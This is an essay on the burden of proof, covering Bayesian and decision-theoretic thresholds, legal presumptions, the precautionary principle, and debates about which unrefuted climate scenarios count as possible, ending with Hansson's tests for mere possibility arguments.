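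A chemist who asks only whether a food additive is harmful has no reason to think a false alarm better or worse than a missed harm, so the evidence needed depends only on the prior probability of harm. A health official may think it worse to approve a harmful additive than to ban a harmless one, and will then ask for stronger evidence of safety, but still has to consider how plausible the harm is.

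### The size of a burden

Bayes' rule turns both burdens into a number. Let p be the prior probability of S and L the likelihood ratio of the evidence for it. The evidence makes S more probable than not if L × p/(1 − p) is greater than 1, so

$$L > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

According to Pigliucci and Boudry, most astronomers think it extremely unlikely that aliens have crossed interstellar space to reach Earth. If the prior probability is 1 in 1,000, a believer who wants to raise it to 50% needs evidence that is 999 times more probable if aliens have visited than if they haven't. Blurry photographs fall far short, because people would take such photographs of balloons and aircraft even if aliens had never visited.

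Costs matter when somebody has to act. Let r be the probability of S after all the evidence, C₁ the cost of acting on S when it is false, and C₂ the cost of failing to act on it when it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − r)C₁, and not acting has an expected cost of rC₂. So it is better to act when

$$(1-r)\,C_1 < r\,C_2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r > \frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}$$

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if a certain danger is real. Taking it needlessly wastes $1 million. Skipping it when the danger is real loses $100 million instead of $1 million, so that mistake costs $99 million. With these costs, the threshold is 1%, meaning the precaution is worth taking if the danger is more than 1% likely to be real.

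The threshold on r is the same as requiring the odds on S to exceed C₁/C₂. Combining this with the prior gives the full burden:

$$L > \frac{C_1}{C_2} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Decision | Cost of wrongly acting | Cost of wrongly not acting | Threshold | L needed if the prior is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convicting a defendant | 10 | 1 | 91% | 990 |
| Finding for the plaintiff in a civil case | 1 | 1 | 50% | 99 |
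| Taking a cheap precaution against a grave danger | 1 | 99 | 1% | 1 |

Two people who agree completely about the evidence for S can still disagree about whether it is enough, and both be right, if they have different decisions to make.

### Innocence and precaution

The figures for convicting a defendant come from the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt.

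The ratio of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted depends on how strong the cases are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains, so a 91% threshold for conviction does not guarantee a ratio of ten to one. If 100 defendants each have a 95% probability of guilt, a court with that threshold convicts them all. About five of them are innocent, and no guilty person goes free.

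The presumption of innocence could also be a rule about the prior probability of guilt. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) proposes that a judge should start with a probability of guilt equal to 1 minus the threshold for conviction. With a threshold of 90%, the judge starts at 10% and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 81. Günther's threshold rises with the severity of the punishment. Using Dutch maximum sentences as an illustration, he gets a threshold of about 91% for murder and 57% for shoplifting, so the judge would start at about 9% for an accused murderer and 43% for an accused shoplifter. A longer sentence doesn't make the accused less likely to be guilty, so these starting probabilities can't be ordinary degrees of belief, although they may be a good way to build caution into a verdict.

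In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) treat the presumption of innocence as a rule about how a court acts, not what it believes. They point out that courts throw out even reliable evidence when the police obtained it illegally, which would make little sense if courts cared only about the truth.

The precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles* interprets this as placing the burden of proof on those who take the risky action. The Rio wording is weaker, since it only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. The *Wingspread Statement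 on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) explicitly places the burden on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

According to IISD's *The Precautionary Principle*, this reversal is one of the most controversial parts of the principle, and opponents complain of over-regulation, as with moratoriums on genetically modified crops. The formula helps separate a reasonable version from an unreasonable one. If the harm would be 99 times as bad as giving up the product, the maker has to show that the probability of harm is below 1%. Requiring proof of no risk would set the threshold at zero, which makes sense only if people lose nothing by giving up the product (C₁ = 0).

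Pigliucci and Boudry warn that the precautionary principle can paralyse policy if people ignore prior probabilities. Anyone who wants to restrict mobile phones because they might cause cancer has to consider how plausible it is that their low-energy radiation could do so. If the maker must show that the probability of harm is below 1%, and the prior probability is one in a million, the maker has met the burden without further evidence.

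Senator Joseph McCarthy applied a precautionary standard to people. He accused one American of Communist sympathies because there was "nothing in the files to disprove Communist connections", an argument with the same form as "no known law forbids it". Pigliucci and Boudry say that we can't tell from its form alone that the argument is fallacious, and that most of us reject it because a false accusation does so much harm. They are right, but the evidence was also very weak. A file would rarely contain proof that someone is not a Communist, so the lack of such proof is almost as likely for an innocent person as for a guilty one.

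### Why the burden does not follow the positive claim

Pigliucci and Boudry reject the common view that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the positive claim, because anyone can restate a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "tachyons exist" means the same as "it is not true that everything is something other than a tachyon".

The rule also fails when the positive claim is already well established. Historians make a positive claim when they say that the Nazis used Zyklon B gas in concentration camps, but the burden of proof is on those who deny it, because the evidence is overwhelming.

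If whoever makes a positive claim has to prove it, then both sides bear the burden of proof in disputes about what the laws of nature allow. "Tachyons exist" is a positive claim, and so is "there is a law that forbids tachyons".

The rule that whoever makes a positive claim must prove it persists because it often agrees with the priors. Most things that people could invent don't exist, so a claim that some new thing exists usually starts out improbable. Pigliucci and Boudry concede that believers in the paranormal usually make the positive claims. They also reject the old saying that nobody can prove a negative, since some negatives are easy to prove. They could easily show that they don't have a million dollars in their pockets, though they have no duty to do so each time someone says they do. Proving that no alien craft has ever landed anywhere would be much harder, because it would take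 constant monitoring of the whole planet.

Believers sometimes use this difficulty to keep sceptics busy. A sceptic who explains one UFO sighting seems to take on a duty to explain all the others, and even committed sceptics admit that up to 10% remain unexplained after investigation. But vague witnesses and poor records would leave some sightings unexplained even if no aliens had ever come. Unexplained sightings are therefore weak evidence for alien visitors, and sceptics don't have to explain them all.

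### Local burdens and "no known law forbids it"

In a long argument, people have to defend smaller claims as well as the main one. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, distinguish a global burden, which stays the same for the whole dispute, from local burdens, which can shift back and forth between the sides.

They adapt an example from John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B is against it. M will invest only if persuaded that it will be profitable, so A has the global burden, and B wins if M remains in doubt. A says that a town planner expects property values to rise. B replies that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A now has to answer the charge of bias. A says that other experts agree, and B has to respond. Throughout, A has to show that the investment will be profitable.

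A dispute about tachyons could go the same way. A critic says that they are impossible because nothing can travel faster than light. The critic has made a claim and so has a local burden to support it. The defender answers that relativity forbids accelerating an ordinary particle past the speed of light, but that neither relativity nor any other known law forbids particles that always travel faster. This fully answers the objection, and the critic should withdraw the claim unless they can name another obstacle. The defender still has to show that tachyons are likely to exist, and has so far given hardly any reason to think so.

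We can calculate how little the remark contributes. Suppose S is a claim that something exists. Let g be the probability that, if S is false, some law rules it out, and let d be the detection rate. If S is true, there is no obstacle to find. If S is false, a search finds an obstacle with probability gd. The likelihood ratio of finding none is therefore

$$L = \frac{1}{1-gd}$$

With g at 0.5 and d at 0.9, L is about 1.8, which raises a prior of 1% to about 1.8%. Making S more probable than not would take an L above 99. Even a perfect search would only double the odds, because if S is false, there is still a 50% chance that no law forbids it. For Russell's teapot, g is practically zero, so the remark that no known law forbids it gives it practically no support.

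The absence of a known law against a hypothesis is stronger evidence where a law is the only likely obstacle. If a scheme for signalling faster than light fails, it almost certainly fails because of a law, so g is close to 1, and a search with a detection rate of 0.9 that finds no such law gives an L of nearly 10. But such schemes start with a very low prior, so this is still not enough.

A critic can also avoid a burden of proof by not claiming that S is false. *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* quotes the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who held in 1987 that a true sceptic says only that a claim is "not proved" and so has nothing to prove, while a critic who claims to have disproved it must support that claim. Walton and Macagno distinguish a dispute, in which both sides defend a thesis, from a dissent, in which one side only raises doubts.

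Truzzi's position is sound as a rule for debate, but his sceptic also "goes on using the established theories", and so in practice acts as if the new claim were false. When a wrong decision would have serious consequences, the sceptic needs a reason to think the claim is improbable enough to ignore.

### Whose prior probabilities count

If people may choose their own priors, each side can put the burden of proof on the other. Pigliucci and Boudry describe a ufologist who has read so many reports of sightings that he now thinks any unexplained sighting probably involves aliens. They answer that priors should come from the consensus of the relevant experts. Ufologists can reply that they are the experts on UFOs and agree with one another. Pigliucci and Boudry respond that the relevant experts are those whose expertise the rest of the scientific community accepts.

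This is a reasonable rule for outsiders, but Dare and Kingsbury argue that consensus is not itself evidence, only shorthand for the evidence that produced it. Both sides have a point, because the value of a consensus depends on what one already knows. Suppose experts come to agree on 60% of true hypotheses of some kind and on 5% of false ones. For someone who has seen none of the studies, the experts' agreement has a likelihood ratio of 12. Someone who has already taken the studies into account should give the agreement little or no extra weight, because it mostly reflects the same evidence.

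A consensus can also be wrong. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report a link with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. The Australian gastroenterology society rejected eight of the 67 submissions for its meeting that year, including Marshall's. A double-blind trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury conclude that doctors had placed too heavy a burden on the new theory.

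They also report a defence of the doctors. The existing drugs healed about 95% of patients within several weeks and were very safe, while the antibiotics had known side effects. These facts may have been a practical reason to wait before changing the treatment, but they were no reason to keep thinking the theory was improbable.

Expert opinion is least useful for hypotheses that are hard to test, because experts have had little chance to find out how reliable their opinions are. Computer scientists widely believed that nobody could multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, but in October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by its AI, that takes fewer. Astronomers have better grounds for doubting alien visits, since they know the distances and what space travel requires. So it helps to ask what the experts base their consensus on. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that when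 experts have no view, the burden arguably falls on whoever makes the new or interesting claim. This settles who should speak first, but the novelty of a claim is at best a rough guide to its probability.

### How the burden moved in the climate dispute

Pigliucci and Boudry write that it was reasonable early on to doubt that people were changing the climate, and that those who said so had the global burden of proof. They think that scientists have since met it and that the burden has passed to those who deny human influence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recorded the change in its reports. In 2007 it judged that human activities were "very likely" the cause of global warming. In its next assessment, which RealClimate (2014) quotes, the panel called it "extremely likely" that human activities had caused more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010.

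In *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability* (2011), the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth proposed reversing the burden of proof. He objected that researchers still began each study by assuming that people had no influence (the null hypothesis, which a test tries to reject) and usually demanded 95% confidence before giving up that assumption. Rainfall, for example, varies so much that researchers often can't reject the hypothesis of no human effect, but they can't reject the hypothesis that people have increased rainfall by 5% either. With data this noisy, the conclusion depends on which hypothesis researchers have to refute.

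The climatologist Roy Spencer wanted natural causes to be the null hypothesis, which would put the burden of proof on those who say humans caused the warming. Skeptical Science replies that natural changes also need a physical mechanism, and that the natural causes scientists have investigated, such as the Sun, volcanoes and the Earth's orbital cycles, can't explain the warming of the past century.

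Curry (2011) objected to treating the matter as a choice between two hypotheses. She argued that almost everyone agrees that "people have no influence" is false, and that rejecting it does not show that people caused most of the warming. She wanted scientists to debate the size of the human contribution. Myles Allen of Oxford defended testing the hypothesis that people caused more than half of the warming, because that share is large enough to matter for policy and the hypothesis is definite enough to test. He thought it would be a mistake to give up such tests. Despite his dispute with Curry, Trenberth also thought it would be more useful to estimate the human share than to ask whether there was one.

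Trenberth compared reversing the burden of proof to changing the prior in Bayesian statistics. If earlier studies have raised the probability of a hypothesis to 95%, the next study should start from odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. The burden has moved only because evidence has accumulated. Someone who starts from those odds can't also cite the earlier studies as additional support.

### Whether burdens belong outside the courtroom

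If the evidential burden is just a consequence of the priors, it may not need a separate name. The philosopher Heck (2017) thinks philosophers who argue about the burden of proof are usually arguing about which position starts out more plausible or has the best arguments so far. Heck compares these disputes to the children's game King of the Hill.

In 2007 Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford objected more systematically that writers on argument had been too quick to borrow the burden of proof from law. Courts need a rule for inconclusive evidence because a trial has to end in a verdict. In many discussions, though, people only want to make their degrees of belief more accurate. An argument that raises someone's confidence from 20% to 35% is then useful whether or not it crosses a threshold.

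Walton and Macagno reply that everyday arguments have the same underlying structure as trials, including a global burden. They argue that we can't tell whether a remark is relevant unless we know what the parties are trying to establish. But people can agree on a question without agreeing that one answer wins by default. Wigmore's example doesn't support their view much either, because M has to decide whether to invest, and Hahn and Oaksford accept that burdens belong in decisions.

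Dare and Kingsbury reach nearly the same conclusion by asking what a discussion is for. An unequal burden is appropriate in court, in formal debates and where safety is at stake, because people there care about something besides the truth. Where truth is the only aim, they think everyone normally has the same duty to give reasons. They allow exceptions when an unequal burden helps uncover the truth. Taxpayers have to prove their income, for instance, because they have the records.

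Everyone can be held to the same standard of proof even though improbable claims need more evidence, because people can need different amounts of new evidence to meet that standard. Defenders of an established theory can cite existing work, while someone who proposes that protons decay has much less to cite and so needs more new evidence.

Hahn and Oaksford are right that a discussion about whether S is true doesn't need a default winner. Prudential burdens are still necessary because people often have to act before the evidence is available, and doing nothing also has consequences.

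### When each side gives the burden to the other

In a dialogue by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, which Dare and Kingsbury quote, Hylas admits he can give no good reason to believe in matter but says he will keep believing in it until someone gives him a good reason not to. Philonous replies that whoever makes the affirmative claim should prove it. Neither remark is evidence about whether matter exists. Shklovsky's rule that every object is natural until proven otherwise and Bilaniuk and Sudarshan's demand that doubters explain why there are no tachyons can produce the same stalemate, with each side waiting for the other to make its case. *Burden Of Proof* (1998) describes this kind of dispute as a negotiation and traces one example through the media debate about astrology, parapsychology and ufology.

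The stalemate ends when both sides state their credences and the reasons for them. Suppose the defender of S gives it 30% and the critic gives it 0.1%. Each can then separate the probability that no law forbids S from the probability that S is true if none does:

| | No law forbids S | S is true if no law forbids it | S is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Critic | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

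The defender and the critic disagree mainly about how often things that the laws allow turn out to exist. They almost agree about whether a law forbids S, although they have been arguing about it. The defender might support the 50% by describing a known process that would produce S, and the critic might support the 0.2% by listing similar proposals that failed. If neither has such a reason, their numbers are guesses, and they should both be less sure of them.

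The defender and the critic may still disagree afterwards, especially if no observation bears on S, but neither wins by default. They can also work out what would change a decision. If S is worth acting on at a probability of 1% or more, the defender should act now, and the critic should act after seeing evidence that is a little more than ten times as probable if S is true as if it is false.

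## Which unrefuted scenarios count in climate science

A government deciding how high to build a sea wall needs a list of sea levels to consider for 2100 before the defenders and critics of every scenario have compared their credences. Philosophers and climate scientists have argued for nearly twenty years about whether scenarios that nobody has refuted belong on such lists by default.

The dispute is about finer predictions that depend on global climate models, such as how far the sea will rise, not about whether people are warming the planet. The philosopher Gregor Betz points out in *Chaos, Plurality, and Model Metrics in Climate Science* that many central findings don't depend on these models. One is that the air holds more carbon dioxide than at any time in the past 650,000 years.

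### Why possibilities instead of probabilities

Climate models are computer programs that simulate the climate from equations for the air, oceans and ice. Research groups have built dozens of them, and the IPCC combines their results into ensembles. In its 2013 report, the IPCC used the spread among the models as a crude measure of uncertainty and the agreement between them as a rough guide to how likely an outcome was.

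Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, calls it a fallacy to treat the share of models that predict something as its probability. That would require the models to be equally likely to be right, and either to cover every possibility or to be a random sample of all possible models. Real ensembles don't meet these conditions, because each group tries to build the best model it can and many groups share assumptions. Suppose nine out of ten models predict that a region will become drier, but all nine treat clouds the same way. If that treatment is wrong, all nine may be wrong, so their agreement is hardly better evidence than a single model's prediction.

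In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, the philosopher Joel Katzav (2025) raises a more general objection. Scientists can check a model against the past climate, but to work out what its successes and failures imply for its predictions about the future, they rely mainly on the models themselves, whose reliability is in question.

His example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south. Fresh water from melting ice can weaken or stop it by making the surface water less salty and so less dense. Around 2010, modellers using the best models could make the circulation collapse this century only by adding about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this flaw affected the models' predictions.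 In the terms used earlier for failed searches, the models had a low detection rate, meaning they would probably have shown no collapse even if one was a real danger. Their agreement that the circulation would survive was therefore weak evidence that it would.

The IPCC has responded to such worries by trusting its ensembles less. In 2013 it rated the range covering the middle 90% of model results only "likely", meaning at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. Under high emissions, it put the likely rise in sea level by 2100 at 0.52 to 0.98 metres. It added that ice-sheet processes missing from the models might contribute a few more tenths of a metre, but gave no probability. Katzav considers this approach an improvement but thinks it still gives planners too little information about higher sea levels.

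If scientists report which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are, the list of outcomes is all the information they give, so the criteria for including an outcome matter a great deal.

### Two rules for the list

Betz's *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* (2009) contrasts two rules. "Modal" here means concerned with possibility.

- **Modal inductivism:** a scenario counts as possible only if someone has positively shown that it is consistent with what we know.
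- **Modal falsificationism:** a scenario counts as possible until someone shows that it is inconsistent with what we know.

Curry explains that people who follow modal falsificationism think up as many scenarios as they can, by any method, then test them and discard those that turn out to be impossible. The rule resembles Leibniz's presumption of possibility, except that it requires a real attempt at refutation. In a later post, Curry writes that the burden of proof falls on the person who says a scenario is possible when the aim is to confirm that claim, and on the person who denies the claim when the aim is to refute it.

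Modal inductivism counts only scenarios that scientists have positively shown to be possible, so it leaves out surprises. It would have left out the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which scientists reported in 1985. Models of the time had predicted only small, slow losses because they lacked the reactions on icy polar clouds that caused the hole. Betz suggests that the main use of complex climate models may be to help people foresee such surprises.

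Similarly, the IPCC's 2001 report based its sea-level range entirely on climate models, although it was already clear that these models did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. Betz calls this the verificationist fallacy, which means treating whatever scientists have not shown to be possible as if they had shown it to be impossible.

A strict inductivist would have to drop most of the model results as well. A simulation doesn't show that its result is consistent with what we know unless all its assumptions are too, and every climate model contains assumptions that its builders know to be false. Betz concludes that producing an outcome in a model isn't enough to show that the outcome is possible.

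Modal falsificationism admits too many scenarios. Betz (2009), in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?*, accepts that under this rule, climate science can't find a robust upper limit to future warming. Scientists can still refute some extreme scenarios. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, cites work by James Hansen and colleagues arguing that the most extreme runaway greenhouse scenarios can be ruled out. A wide gap remains between those scenarios and the warming most scientists expect.

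Betz replies that the missing limit is a reason to cut emissions more drastically, not an objection to the rule. But *Philosophical reflections on climate model projections* (2012) warns that we can exaggerate our uncertainty if we don't check that the possibilities we consider are real ones. The limit is missing partly because outcomes are so hard to refute. If scientists showed that one kind of ice collapse can't raise the sea by two metres this century, some other process still might, perhaps one that nobody has thought of. Betz himself calls overlooking this the "ignoring surprise" fallacy. Many outcomes will therefore stay on the list whether or not the climate could ever produce them.

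### Grades of possibility

Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that the dilemma arises only because people sort scenarios into possible and impossible. He would tell planners what has been established about each one:

| Grade | What someone has shown | An example for sea level in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The scenario is consistent with what we know | A rise within a range that well-tested science supports |
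| Merely unrefuted | Nothing either way | A much larger rise, from ice processes that scientists barely understand |
| Refuted | The scenario is inconsistent with what we know | A rise of 100 metres, since melting all the ice on Earth would add only about 70 |

A verified possibility can still be false, because "verified" means only that someone has shown the scenario to be consistent with what we know. People may also be unable to bring it about. In 2011 the environmental group WWF published a scenario in which the world runs on renewable energy by 2050, and described this as an achievable goal. Betz objects that the scenario depended on many favourable assumptions, and that nobody had shown that governments could make them come true.

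Planners can use these grades to consider surprising scenarios without treating them as equal to well-supported ones. The middle grade is very broad, though, and includes both scenarios with good preliminary evidence and newly invented ones with none. Betz also acknowledges that the grades don't fit the standard rules for rational decisions.

Curry divides the scale further, into six classes with numerical values. Outcomes with strong support from theory and evidence get 1, outcomes that have happened before under comparable conditions get 0.8 or more, and those that depend on a model and plausible inputs get between 0.1 and 0.5. Curry says these numbers are not probabilities. But people already overestimate the chance of outcomes described as "possible", so many planners would probably read 0.5 as a 50% chance.

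The class below 0.1, "borderline impossible", has a worse problem, because a scenario belongs there if experts seriously disagree about whether it is possible. In a survey, 90 sea-level experts estimated the level that had a 17% chance of being exceeded under strong warming. Their combined estimate was around 1 metre, but six of them put the level above 2.5 metres, and one put it above 6. Such wide disagreement shows that the field doesn't know the answer, which is no reason to call the higher levels nearly impossible.

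### Katzav's standard

Katzav thinks much of the trouble comes from the usual definition of epistemic possibility, which counts a claim as possible unless we recognise that what we know excludes it. Under this definition, a claim is possible even if we know nothing about the matter.

For example, a six-year-old might suspect that a neighbour the same age hacks into the family's offline world in the building game Minecraft while everyone is asleep and the computer is off. The child might think the neighbour improves the graphics, and that everything returns to normal whenever the family looks. Nothing the child knows about computers rules this out. Katzav argues against planning around such possibilities because there are too many to think through and perhaps none could ever happen.

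Some philosophers add that a claim is possible only if further practicable investigation would not show it to be false, as a careful reading of the log would have done for the claim of Hacking's salvage crew. Katzav answers with the example of the next ice age, which carbon dioxide emissions may delay. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists had only very simple models of this effect, so no research they could have done would have refuted an estimate that the delay would last, say, 30,000 years. The estimate would have met the added condition even though they knew almost nothing about how long the delay would be.

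Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, also rejects the definition that Betz uses, on which a claim is possible if it is consistent with everything we know. He thinks it asks too much, because no study can test a climate prediction against everything known, and scientists would have almost no possibilities to report. His own standard has two conditions:

- Nobody knows that the claim is false.
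- It fits what we know, at least roughly, about how the relevant part of the world basically works, meaning both its circumstances and its laws or mechanisms.

To meet the second condition, scientists have to show that circumstances and laws similar to the actual ones could bring the outcome about. Katzav argues that climate scientists already reason this way. They accepted that emissions might delay the next ice age only after models of intermediate complexity, which represent the whole climate system crudely, simulated the delay. Results from simpler models had not persuaded them.

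A harder case is the collapse of ice cliffs in Antarctica. Floating ice shelves hold back some of the ice on land. If the shelves melt, they may expose cliffs tall enough to collapse under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard simulated this process and found that Antarctica might add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. Katzav thinks the evidence is still too limited and contradictory to show that so much ice loss is possible by then.

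He contrasts the ice cliffs with a supervolcano, which is also unlikely to erupt by 2100. We know that supervolcanoes erupt and roughly how often, so a low probability describes our knowledge well. Giving the ice cliffs the same low probability wouldn't show that we may learn they are much more dangerous, or not dangerous at all. He is right that a single number doesn't show this, but people who use probabilities can also say how far they expect the number to move. One more study should hardly change a 1% credence in an eruption, but it might raise a 1% credence in the ice cliffs to 20%.

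Katzav recommends possibility theory, a branch of mathematics that gives each scenario a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). He thinks people should take fully possible scenarios seriously when they make decisions. Partly possible scenarios range from ones nobody needs to consider, to ones that deserve research, to ones where it is unclear whether anyone should act on them. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two numbers, not their sum. If one model has shown that an outcome is fully possible, its number stays at 1 when nine more models agree, so agreement among similar models can't create false confidence.

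The rule for evidence, where Π stands for possibility, is

$$\Pi(S|E) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\Pi(E|S)}{\Pi(E|\text{not-}S)}\right)$$

Katzav considers it an advantage that this formula needs no prior, but this is also a weakness for hypotheses that are hard to test. An astronomer's failure to find Russell's teapot is fully possible whether or not the teapot exists, so both numbers in the fraction are 1, and the teapot comes out as fully possible. Bayes' rule would leave its probability at the tiny prior. Only Katzav's standard keeps the teapot off the list, since nothing like the technology of 1952 could have put it in orbit. The standard therefore largely takes the place of a prior, and people who would have disagreed about the prior will probably disagree about how to apply the standard.

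### When models support probabilities

Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that we can often use climate models to work out how probable outcomes are. Simplification alone doesn't make a model unreliable. Astronomers can calculate the speeds of planets correctly by treating them as points, even though this gets their density badly wrong. Climate models since the 1970s have also predicted quite well how much the planet warms as greenhouse gases increase.

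His best example is the research that shows how much of the warming people have caused. In simplified form, scientists fit the equation

$$Y = \sum_i \beta_i X_i + \upsilon$$

Here Y is the observed warming, and each X is the pattern that one cause would produce. Different causes would distribute heat differently, and the observed pattern is that the lower air has warmed while the upper atmosphere has cooled. Each β is the share of the warming due to that cause, and υ is the climate's natural variation. A β of 0.95 for greenhouse gases means they caused 95% of the warming. The patterns usually come from climate models. If models showed only what is possible, this research would show only that people have possibly warmed the planet, which badly understates the evidence.

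Katzav replies that he never argued that models are unreliable because they simplify. He accepts the models' successes and asks what they imply for other predictions. A model's good record on twentieth-century global temperature doesn't show that it is right about the Atlantic circulation. This is a sound reply to the argument from the models' record, but he does not address the research on the causes of warming, which remains the strongest reason not to apply his view everywhere.

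They also disagree about extreme outcomes. Dethier calculates that even if models were a random sample from the true range of outcomes, it would take fourteen of them to have an even chance of including one from the most extreme 5%, since 1 − 0.95^14 is about 0.51. A list of model results will therefore tend to miss extremes. People who use probabilities can correct for this by treating the true outcome as one more draw from the same population as the models, which widens the range.

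Katzav objects that if all climate models share a bias, the truth doesn't come from the same population as their results. In every model around 2010, stopping the Atlantic circulation took far too much fresh water, and fitting a wider curve to the results would not have corrected that.

Each of them is right about his own best case. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the models' results would be if the prediction were false. Models that were badly wrong about greenhouse warming would probably not have matched decades of later measurements, so their success is good evidence. The models of the Atlantic would probably have shown no collapse whether or not the prediction was true. Dethier proposes deciding case by case, and adds that scientists might calculate with probabilities and report only possibilities at the end, just as they round a measurement only after the last step.

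### Scenarios that no known law forbids

Scenarios from outside climate science show how much the rules differ:

| Scenario | Modal inductivism | Modal falsificationism | Katzav's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B⁰ meson decaying into two muons, before anyone had seen it | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Perfect copying of a single photon, in 1981 | Does not count | Counts | Probably counts |
| Tachyons, today | Do not count | Count | Do not count |
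| Russell's teapot, in 1952 | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

Pointing out that no known law forbids S is enough to make S count only under modal falsificationism, and only if someone has tried to refute S. On Betz's scale, it puts S in the middle grade, along with Russell's teapot. Under Katzav's standard, the defender of S also has to describe a process that could bring S about from the way things are now. Physicists could do this for the B⁰ meson, but nobody has done it for tachyons.

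Katzav's standard is reasonable, but it can admit impossible scenarios and exclude real ones. Lasers amplify light, so in 1981 a known mechanism seemed able to copy a photon. But quantum mechanics forbids perfect copies, although it allows imperfect ones. Approximate knowledge is a poor guide to whether an exact law forbids something. Katzav's standard would have excluded the ozone hole in 1980, because nobody yet knew the reactions that cause it. Modal falsificationism would have admitted the hole, but only if someone had thought of it.

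The choice of rule should therefore depend on what the list is for. Modal falsificationism suits a list of ideas to investigate, because a wrong entry usually takes only a little research time and a short list is likely to miss another surprise like the ozone hole. Katzav's standard is better for a list of scenarios to plan for, where every extra entry draws money and attention away from the others. For example, a physicist can reasonably spend a month looking for tachyons even though no government has any reason to prepare for them.

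## Acting on a bare possibility

Governments and companies often have to decide about a technology before anyone can say what it will do, so people argue from what it *could* do. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls such arguments mere possibility arguments. In the negative form, A can lead to B and B would be bad, so we should not do A. In the positive form, A can lead to B and B would be good, so we should do A.

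His examples come from nanotechnology, the engineering of objects not much larger than molecules. Opponents said it could produce new means of mind control, and enthusiasts said it could produce tiny devices that clear blocked arteries. Nobody knew whether either was feasible, and each side noticed only how speculative the other's predictions were.

Sometimes a speaker who says that something "can" happen could also give its probability. Someone tells a smoker that cigarettes can kill, and the smoker answers that newspapers report the same of eggs, meat and milk. The first speaker can reply that about half of smokers die early because of smoking. Hansson focuses on cases where nobody has such a figure.

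Even a bare possibility can justify caution. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it may be loaded. Hansson thinks the visitor should heed the warning although there is no reason at all to believe that the pistol is loaded. The visitor gives up only a joke by refraining, so even a tiny chance that the pistol is loaded is enough to justify caution. Hansson slightly overstates the lack of evidence, though, since people do load pistols and sometimes shoot themselves with guns they thought were empty.

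The same form of argument is weaker against nanodevices that would carry drugs to a particular organ. They might have toxic effects that appear only after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than present treatments do. Stopping the research could therefore mean losing a large benefit.

The main difficulty is that anyone can invent mere possibility arguments without limit. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could almost any failure to act. People who try to weigh such possibilities tend to err by considering only the ones somebody has happened to mention, or by choosing the ones that support what they already think.

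### Hansson's two tests

The test of alternative effects is whether A could just as plausibly lead to another outcome that is at least as important and supports the opposite conclusion. For example, brain implants might let someone control another person's behaviour, but they might also restore disabled people's movement and sense of touch. If the second outcome is no less plausible and at least as important, the argument against implants fails. Hansson adds in a note that if the two are only equally important, they cancel out, which gives no reason to go ahead.

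Applying the test can take several rounds. Critics of nanotechnology warned that armies could attack with flying robots the size of insects. Hansson suggests that the robots could also gather intelligence, which might make war less likely if each side could see what the other was doing. The critic can answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and the defender that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson does not settle the dispute, but in each round someone has to state an assumption, such as that better intelligence prevents wars.

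The test of alternative causes is whether the outcome is just as plausible without A. Some people objected to nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between those who have it and those who do not. Any useful new technology could do this, including whichever one was funded instead, so the objection is no reason to single out nanotechnology. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology. Without an outline of how either would do it, the prospect supports research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

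Probabilities, where people have them, show why these are the right comparisons. If V(B) is the value of an outcome B, negative for a bad one, then the expected gain from doing A is

$$\sum_B \big[P(B|A) - P(B|\text{not-}A)\big]\,V(B)$$

An outcome that is equally likely either way has a bracket of zero and drops out. The test of alternative causes checks for such outcomes, and the test of alternative effects checks for terms of opposite sign that offset each other.

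Hansson deliberately considers only mere possibilities, partly because in nanotechnology there was often nothing better to work with. He admits that the tests are only a beginning. They compare one possibility with another, and passing both tests shows only that an argument deserves closer examination.

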